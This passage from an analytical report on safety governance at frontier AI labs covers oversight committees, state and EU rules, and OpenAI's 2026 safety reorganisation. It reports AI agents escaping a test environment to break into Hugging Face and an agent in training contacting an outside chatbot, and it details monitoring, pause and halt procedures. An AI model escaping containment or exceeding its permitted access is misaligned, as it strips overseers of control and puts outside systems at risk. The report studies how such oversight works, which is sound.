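Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. It would probably set the company back less than that, since its researchers and chips could do other work in the meantime. The company could also still offer the model to selected customers during a hold on general release.

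Anthropic is not known to have paused while its policy implied that it would, but it did pause nine months after dropping that promise. This supports its claim that the February rewrite did not mean it had stopped caring about safety. The pause is a poor test of the company's internal checks, however, because the chief executive wanted it.

### Could anyone inside Anthropic have forced it?

The RSO had the best formal means to intervene. The policy gives the officer a say over both development and deployment, so a refusal might have blocked the training run or a release, at least until the company replaced the officer or changed the rule. It is not known whether the RSO asked to block either one. In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei wrote only that "we" had decided to require a higher standard.

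The board of directors could have ordered both steps, since it has legal authority over the company. But if the board still had three directors from each side, as it did in early October, the trust's appointees would have needed another vote or Amodei's support. The trust itself could not have ordered a delay. It could have filled the vacant seat and hoped that its four directors would agree, but that would have been slow when a training run was about to start.

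The written policy also does not appear to have required a delay. Amodei described the labs as only months apart in the race, which suggests that Anthropic lacked the clear lead that would have triggered one of its conditional promises. However, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Anthropic had activated part of the policy that month. It is unclear whether this was related to the delay.

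Employees may have had some informal influence. By September, many of them and some senior leaders had signed a letter calling for labs to coordinate their pace. As Turner found at Google, signatures don't necessarily change a company's decisions, but they have more influence when some senior leaders sign too.

Anthropic's leaders most likely chose both steps, perhaps on the advice of their safety and security staff, and could therefore reverse them just as freely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point about the September changes, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

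Anthropic may still turn its choice into a rule. In October it gave itself until 15 January 2027 to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). As of 2 December, two days after Amodei's announcement, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as the latest. Training could resume in January before the new framework is ready.

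## Staffing and powers required by law or legal settlement, 2025–2026

In October 2025, OpenAI promised California's attorney general that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the group of directors who oversee its safety decisions, would keep the power to halt a release. OpenAI therefore has less freedom to change the SSC than Anthropic has to change its Responsible Scaling Officer role, which was created by a policy Anthropic can rewrite at any time. The EU, California and New York also adopted rules in 2025 about how labs organise their safety work, but these mostly let each company design its own arrangements.

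### The committee before the settlement

When OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. According to OpenAI (2024), the SSC's members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees. Altman was therefore helping to review safety procedures he was responsible for, alongside people who worked for him. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June.

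Less than four months later, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a committee of four directors, none of them an employee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, head of the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Nakasone, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Management would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. But the board had granted this power itself and could have taken it back.

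### What OpenAI promised California

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control it. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises charities and could have objected. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the terms on which he agreed not to:

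- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
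- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and see the information its directors regularly receive.
- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission.

Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar promise about directors, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

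O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. The important addition was an outsider who could enforce them, which OpenAI's promise of computing power to Superalignment had lacked. California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. The nonprofit must also notify the attorney general before making any material change to the SSC's authority.

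The memorandum is less clear about how the SSC's power works. An approval right suggests that a release must wait until the SSC agrees, while a power to halt releases suggests that OpenAI can go ahead unless the SSC acts in time. Kolter told O'Brien that the SSC could "request delays", which sounds weaker than either. The contract between the company and the nonprofit should settle the question, but OpenAI, which had to give Bonta a copy, has not published it. The SSC's powers also depend on a September 2024 board resolution that is apparently not public either, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan.

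The memorandum promises staff and resources to the nonprofit as a whole, but it doesn't set a budget or a number of posts for the SSC. This is weaker than the promise described in *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard published about a year after the deal, which says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. That would be a strong protection if the nonprofit's directors were independent of the company, but most of them also sit on the company's board.

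### Paul Christiano and the overlapping boards

On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as the second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

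*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, because the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. That is fair as a description of the numbers, but it gives too little credit to the choice of Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. OpenAI would probably have chosen someone else if it had only wanted to meet a deadline with a director who wouldn't challenge it.

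The deadline may not be the only reason for the appointment. OpenAI made it less than two months after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, and it badly needed to reassure people. In July, under less public pressure, it had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince as new directors on both boards. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), both directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

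The overlap could also affect the SSC. If its four original members all remain, Christiano's arrival makes five, three of whom also sit on the company's board. If those three voted together against Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the nonprofit's board, they would win 3–2. OpenAI has not explained how the SSC votes, and the directors with two roles may well side with Kolter and Christiano. But they also have reasons to favour faster growth. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases.

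Holders of two-thirds of the company's shares can vote to remove its directors, up to a third of them in any year. They cannot remove Kolter and Christiano this way, because the two serve only on the nonprofit's board. But the memorandum does not protect them from removal by their colleagues at the nonprofit. It named Kolter as chair when the restructuring took effect, without guaranteeing him a term.

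### Part-time directors and borrowed information

The critics mainly complain that a few people with other jobs cannot oversee a company that trains and releases models all year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to helping the SSC, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. People from two advocacy groups wrote the report, and one of them, Nathan Calvin of Encode, had received a subpoena from OpenAI during the Musk lawsuit, so they are not neutral. But OpenAI could easily refute the finding about staff by naming them.

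OpenAI does not appear to have answered this charge directly. Its closest answer came at the Musk trial, where Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He replied that the company did the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI also said in its 2024 update that the SSC would hear regularly from the company's safety and security teams.

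The employees who brief the SSC work for the managers whose launches it may need to delay. There is a reasonable argument for relying on them, since boards everywhere get information from employees, and OpenAI's researchers know its models better than a separate nonprofit staff would. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the memorandum gives the SSC formal authority, but its real authority depends on *E*, the chance that it learns enough to disagree. Part-time members with no investigators of their own will have a low *E* for anything management leaves out of a briefing. Not For Private Gain could not establish, for example, whether OpenAI had told the SSC about its earlier failures to contain its models.

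A small staff would help a great deal. Ten investigators could read test results before management summarised them, interview researchers and check whether the company had followed the SSC's earlier instructions. At $500,000 each, they would cost $5 million a year, or 0.5% of the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in the year from March 2026.

### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He had to answer under oath at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026, where he testified that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also held up models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

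Kolter's testimony is unusually good evidence that an oversight body at a frontier lab has slowed releases. It is better evidence than Horvitz's remark that Microsoft had lost significant sales, because Kolter was testifying about his own committee and gave a number. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, since they suggest that OpenAI generally waited for the SSC to finish its review. In practice, the SSC may already have something close to a right to approve releases.

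The testimony doesn't reveal which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or how much the delays cost. A company has little reason to resist a three-day delay. If OpenAI had accepted a three-month delay to an important model while a competitor was about to release its own, that would be much stronger evidence of the SSC's authority. The SSC may also have asked only for delays it expected the company to accept.

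### What public rules require inside a lab

The memorandum binds only OpenAI. Other labs face more general rules, which differ in how far they reach into a company.

| Rule | Required people | Required process | Power to stop a release | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI memorandum | A committee and two nonprofit-only directors | Annual public report and regular meetings with the state | Yes, held by the committee | California's attorney general |
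| EU Code of Practice | Senior people responsible for four kinds of work | Risk assessment, assurance and incident reports | No individual veto, but the company must find the risk acceptable | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | None | Published framework, incident reports and an anonymous reporting channel | None | California's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Published framework and incident reports | None | New York's attorney general and a new state office |

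### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds details on how to organise this work, which the Act doesn't specify. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can more easily show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI (2026) describes itself as the first US company to sign. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed, while Meta refused.

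The Code's safety chapter asks signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. It presumes that a company has done this properly if it assigns four kinds of work:

- Oversight goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks goes to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research.
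- Support and monitoring go to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities.
- Assurance goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who checks whether the system works and reports to the overseers.

The Code comes closer to mandated staffing than anything in the American laws. It also separates the person who monitors a risk from the person who benefits from taking it. Kaplan is both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer, which is hard to reconcile with the Code if Anthropic relies on the first post to meet the monitoring requirement. Anthropic may have given the monitoring role to someone else, and it could also argue that its arrangement works equally well.

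Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code does not define "enough" as a percentage or a minimum headcount, but a regulator could use the requirement to ask why a safety team had lost half its staff or could not get chips for its tests.

The assurance role resembles the internal audit team that Schuett proposed for AI labs. The Code separately requires outside experts to evaluate many models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Because those experts test the model and the auditors examine the company, a lab could pass one check and fail the other.

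Under the Code, a company may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risk acceptable, but it uses criteria it sets itself, and the monitoring executive has no right to block a release. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, and no fine for a lab's internal organisation appears to have been made public by early December.

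### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The framework must also describe the company's internal governance practices for ensuring that it does these things.

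SB 53 requires a company to describe its governance but does not prescribe a structure. A company could write that a committee of five full-time experts must approve every release, or that the chief executive decides after reading a memo. Once the company publishes its framework, it must follow it, including any commitments it made voluntarily. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to comply with the framework.

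Companies can respond to these requirements by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and found it weaker in several places. The older document commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The newer one also leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient and mostly covers models used outside the company. OpenAI kept both documents in force, but the state can most easily punish breaches of the newer one.

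SB 53 is stronger on protecting staff. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with power to investigate, and they can sue if they suffer retaliation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. These reports could give a body like the SSC useful information that doesn't pass through management's briefings.

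SB 53's list of protected recipients leaves out journalists and independent safety organisations. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who then wrote to the SSC and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied dealing with outside organisations beyond the mandates of their jobs and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their letter gives only their side. If OpenAI had dismissed someone for sharing a safety concern with an outside evaluator, SB 53 might not have protected them, because such evaluators are not on the list. This gap may become more important as labs give outside evaluators a larger role.

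### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have required large developers to put senior staff in charge of complying with their safety plans, and would have banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and replaced the original safety plans with a duty to publish a framework that covers governance.

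The final act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the act has no special protection for lab employees, although New York's general whistleblower law covers some of the same reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet enforceable.

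The new office may turn out to be the most valuable part. Specialists who see reports from several labs can learn what a competent safety function looks like and notice when one company falls behind, whereas an attorney general's staff must deal with every kind of lawbreaking.

### California takes OpenAI to court

At the end of September 2026, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November and, in the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

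Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta argues OpenAI is a public nuisance and made deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

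The claims that Boone describes rest on broad legal principles, not on the SSC's staffing. This may be sensible, because a judge can more easily recognise a false statement or a dangerous practice than decide how many investigators a committee needs. Some critics have claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026 violated SB 53, California's AI safety law, but no penalty under the law is publicly known.

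The memorandum may still influence events outside court. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. Nothing about these meetings is public, so outsiders can't tell whether he has won any changes or learned much from them.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, reports that all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

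Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the rules for university review boards, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The company would therefore have a strong incentive to cooperate with the regulator, but also a reason to lobby for quick approvals. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could learn of a problem months before release, which an agency that reads finished reports cannot do.

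In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that it would voluntarily host four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its published protocols cover access, conflicts of interest and what the assessors may publish. OpenAI can decline to renew an assessor it finds troublesome, whereas a company could not lawfully remove an evaluator whom Congress had placed there.

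The SAFE AI Act might take effect too late for the period its supporters worry about most. Most of its provisions would start about 18 months after it became law. In September 2026, Christiano cited OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, or by about March 2028. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. Forecasts like OpenAI's are very uncertain, but requiring the first evaluators to be placed sooner would be a precaution with little downside.

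All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to replace state rules on the same risks, which would spare labs from overlapping requirements. That change could also remove California's protections before anyone knew whether the federal regulator worked.

### Box-ticking, cost and capture

The best argument for legal mandates is that companies have repeatedly abandoned voluntary arrangements when they became expensive. A law gives outsiders the right to object and makes it harder for a company to change its arrangements quietly. The memorandum has already secured a second independent director and kept a committee that has delayed at least two models, though OpenAI might have done both anyway.

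Critics can fairly reply that companies will meet the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose, and OpenAI's narrower framework is a good example. Calvin told O'Brien that the promises to California could be a really big deal or "just be the words on paper". Rules that require only disclosure are especially vulnerable, because a company can comply by accurately describing a weak system. Requiring companies to appoint someone is somewhat better, but a company can make the job part-time and keep its holder poorly informed, as has happened with some data protection officers.

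Cost is a weaker objection for the largest labs, because salaries for a safety committee's staff would be trivial compared with what these companies spend on chips. Delays could cost far more, but a power to delay is worthless if nobody may use it when a delay is expensive. The objection is stronger for smaller developers, because audits and reports could take up much of a small team's time. SB 53's revenue threshold largely deals with this. A big company's support for regulation may also be partly self-interested. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to add requirements to SB 53, including independent audits and shutdown controls. These could improve safety, but OpenAI could also afford them more easily than a new competitor could.

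Capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of the company they oversee, is harder to prevent. An internal risk officer depends on the lab for pay and promotion. A government evaluator may hope for a job there at several times the salary, and may grow fond of colleagues they see every day. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring senior officials to influence regulation. Christiano's appointment shows that the problem can arise even when everyone behaves properly. He is still a senior adviser at the federal centre that tests AI models, according to the OpenAI Foundation, but must now stay out of all the centre's model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. The government therefore lost much of his help with the work he knew best when he brought his expertise to the SSC.

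Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, so banning all movement between labs and government would leave both short of competent staff. Congress could instead rotate evaluators between companies, pay them well, and bar them for a year or two from working for a lab they had inspected. It could also require a lab to keep a written record of any decision to release a model over an evaluator's objection, and to send that record to the regulator before the release. The regulator would then know when a lab had ignored a strong objection, though an evaluator who had become too friendly with the lab would still write weak ones.

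## A separate safety team or safety inside research: OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's memorandum with California protects the powers of a committee of directors, but managers can still reorganise the employees whose work the committee relies on, and they did so repeatedly in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in revived the argument over whether a lab needs a standalone safety team, with its own head and reporting line, or should place its safety staff inside research.

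| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team |
| 4–5 July | An internal service that the agents had misused fails, and OpenAI begins a security response the next day |
| 10 July | News breaks that safety teams will report to a research leader and that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, is leaving |
| End of July | Reported end of the Preparedness team |
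| 7 August | OpenAI determines that Astra, an unreleased model, may have critical cyberattack capabilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and denies disbanding Preparedness |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 1 October | News breaks that OpenAI has dismissed three safety employees |

### What happened to the Preparedness team

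When Mission Alignment, which had inherited some of AGI Readiness's projects, closed, OpenAI lost another group that looked at long-term questions. The July merger was a bigger change. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wired report that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Her title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke on an interim basis. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

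The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which is based on that report, responsibility passed to senior staff in existing teams, with different people in charge of biological risks and cyberattacks. OpenAI called this streamlining. Dylan Scandinaro, whom it had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

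OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

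Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate dangers, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. It is unclear from OpenAI's reply who took over Scandinaro's task of judging the risks together. Jain presumably did, in addition to running the rest of safety systems. OpenAI had already spread this work across several teams in 2025, before it hired Scandinaro.

Even if OpenAI's denial is right, Preparedness was no longer a standalone team by the end of July, because it had reported through Glaese since the merger.

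The closure came after the break-in and so could not have caused it, although some critics have placed it first. OpenAI's own report, summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, dates the break-in to July and the start of the security response to 5 July, weeks before the reported closure. The Next Web writes that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dates but would put its start even earlier. The order is less clear for the merger, which became public five days after the security response began. Chen may have decided on it earlier, and OpenAI has not explained whether the incident influenced him.

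### The case for working inside research

Safety staff who work alongside researchers can learn of a danger long before anyone proposes a release. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A team that waited for product launches would never have reviewed it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was arguing for better access for outsiders, but the point applies equally to a lab's own staff.

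Research and safety staff also need each other's knowledge. After the break-in, OpenAI had to isolate risky jobs from the internet, remove potentially vulnerable shared services and monitor far more of its models' activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. A separate safety team would have to persuade researchers to give up that much, and Superalignment had trouble getting the computing power OpenAI had promised it. A leader in charge of both research and safety can assign it herself.

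Such a leader can also act faster. Glaese should be able to stop an experiment and assign people to investigate it without first negotiating with another department. She was also frank about the disruption from the August pause. "We are very far from everything running back to normal," she said, according to Forkast, while OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold. This is some evidence that a leader with research duties will accept an expensive delay, although the break-in had put OpenAI under great pressure to slow down.

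Another, less flattering argument for merging the two is that a central team may write careful warnings that nobody acts on, because the people who could act are in another department. Microsoft made a similar argument in 2022 when it moved ethics staff into its product teams.

### The case for a separate team

A separate team can look at all the risks together. Suppose a model can escape only if three safeguards fail in the same month, and a different manager is responsible for each one. Each manager estimates a 10% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of an escape is 0.1%, so each manager could reasonably tolerate a weakness. But if the three safeguards depend on one shared service, they may fail together, and the chance could be close to 10%. A team that studies the whole system is more likely to notice the shared service.

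This example resembles what OpenAI had to fix. In August it wrote that it had designed its new controls so that one compromised job or service could not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. The three subject leaders could find such problems if Jain brought them together often enough, but someone needs the time and the duty to do it.

A separate team can also object without first convincing the person responsible for research progress. If Jain thinks a training run is too dangerous and Glaese disagrees, Jain has to appeal to someone above her own manager, probably Chen, who also runs research. If Glaese weighs the danger against the delay and decides to continue, nobody has overruled a safety team, and there may be no record of a disagreement. Safety staff chosen by a research leader may have real authority, as a hand-picked committee can, but they may also be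 less likely to disagree with her on the most important questions.

OpenAI's decision to slow Astra in August is the best evidence that the company can still restrain its research under the merged structure. It reached its conclusion about Astra's cyberattack capabilities about a week after the reported end of Preparedness, and it held back training that it badly wanted to do. But the circumstances made restraint unusually easy. The break-in had just embarrassed the company, and much of the testing may have taken place while Preparedness was still one team. OpenAI's written Preparedness Framework had also committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI has not identified who made the decision.

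None of this shows that either structure caused the break-in. OpenAI had a Preparedness team and a head of safety systems in early July, and the break-in happened anyway. There is also no evidence that merging safety with research a few months earlier would have stopped it. A gap in coverage is a more direct explanation. The agents were in an evaluation, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had concentrated on models used by its staff and on frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, applied its risk process to models used inside the company only "in some cases". Either kind of team could have closed or missed these gaps.

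### Three dismissals

The argument about reporting lines became more personal in October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were researchers who had helped investigate the break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

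OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in.

The former employees give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had looked at an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to it for recruiting work, and that its IT staff had not completed her request to remove that access. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three also denied leaking the concerns about how well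 OpenAI could monitor Astra that *The Information* had reported on 1 September.

Outsiders can't judge which account is right. A lab has to protect its security arrangements, and an employee may sincerely believe that a disclosure was part of the job when it was not. OpenAI may also have had legal reasons for not discussing individuals in public. But it could have given each person a written explanation, and Korbak says he did not get one. Because the charge was serious and the timing awkward, a detailed explanation would have been in the company's interest if it had a strong case.

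The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors much more tightly. OpenAI announced new work with METR in November, so the first fear did not come true, but the second is harder to rule out.

### Why job security affects authority

Safety staff who fear for their jobs may keep unwelcome information to themselves. Their formal position stays the same and the company's procedures still look sound, but the staff have less real authority because the decision-maker never hears their objections.

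The effect is greatest when only a few people understand a problem. Suppose ten employees notice a flaw and each has a 30% chance of raising it. At least one of them will speak up about 97% of the time. If a few dismissals reduce each person's chance to 5%, the company will hear about the flaw only 40% of the time. If only two people notice it, the same change lowers the figure from 51% to about 10%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real employees influence each other. But probably only a handful of specialists can see many of the dangers in a frontier model.

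Unclear reasons for dismissal make this worse. Employees who know that a colleague was fired for copying secret files can avoid doing the same, but if they know only that colleagues who worked with outside investigators were dismissed for breaking trust, they may avoid outside investigators altogether. Wang publicly warned remaining staff that they could be next "without being told why". Unclear reasons can have this effect even if OpenAI did not intend to frighten anyone.

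A separate team would not necessarily have protected the three. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. A standalone team helps its members only if its head is willing to defend them, and the head can lose their job too. A rule against dismissing people for doing their jobs, like the one that protects data protection officers under EU law, would apply wherever in the company they worked. It would not cover misconduct, so OpenAI could still have dismissed the three if its account is right, but it would have had to prove its case to someone outside the company.

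### Who can stop a run, and who can restart it

OpenAI changed its procedures more clearly than its structure. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models on research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (a training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

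The pause was partial, and some of Astra's training continued under stricter security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development, and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained its pause rule. Most of that document dated from 2023, so there were good reasons to update it, but the company was revising its threshold rules in the same month that one of them began to constrain its work, much as Anthropic had done in February.

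Under the August post's emergency rule, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This is a good rule because uncertainty leads to a pause, and the people who want to continue have to provide the evidence. But OpenAI did not specify whether one team can order a pause when another objects. This detail may matter more to the safety team's authority than who it reports to. If all three teams have to agree, the researchers can block a pause of their own experiment. If any team can act alone, the safety team has real power over training even though it reports to a research leader.

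The procedure was soon tested. On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If this was a top-priority alert, they took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. OpenAI may have given it a lower priority because the agent's internet access was limited. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added two independent layers of blocking.

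OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November, describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It covers all research jobs that run a model, and stops their output if Control Room itself fails. Previously, stopping a job could depend on whether a researcher had included a way to stop it in their own program. The new system removes that problem, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. If the delay on 20 September came mostly from people trying to work out what had happened, Control Room would have done little to shorten it.

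OpenAI no longer relies on a person to decide whether to stop a training job when its monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The system stops the job automatically and alerts the security staff.

Deciding when to restart is harder than pausing. An hour's pause disrupts a lab's work very little, so even an ambitious research leader may accept it. The disruption grows with each further day, and so does the pressure on whoever can lift the pause. In its August post, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had worked through the jobs to decide which could safely resume. It did not name the people who made those decisions or anyone who could overrule them. If the same research leaders who want a run to continue can restart it, a safety team with the power to stop it can only delay it briefly. By contrast, when a university review board suspends its approval of a study, no dean can restore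 it.

OpenAI could settle this with little effort by naming a person outside research who must approve any restart after a serious alert, and by sending the reasons for each decision to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

### Reviews during training

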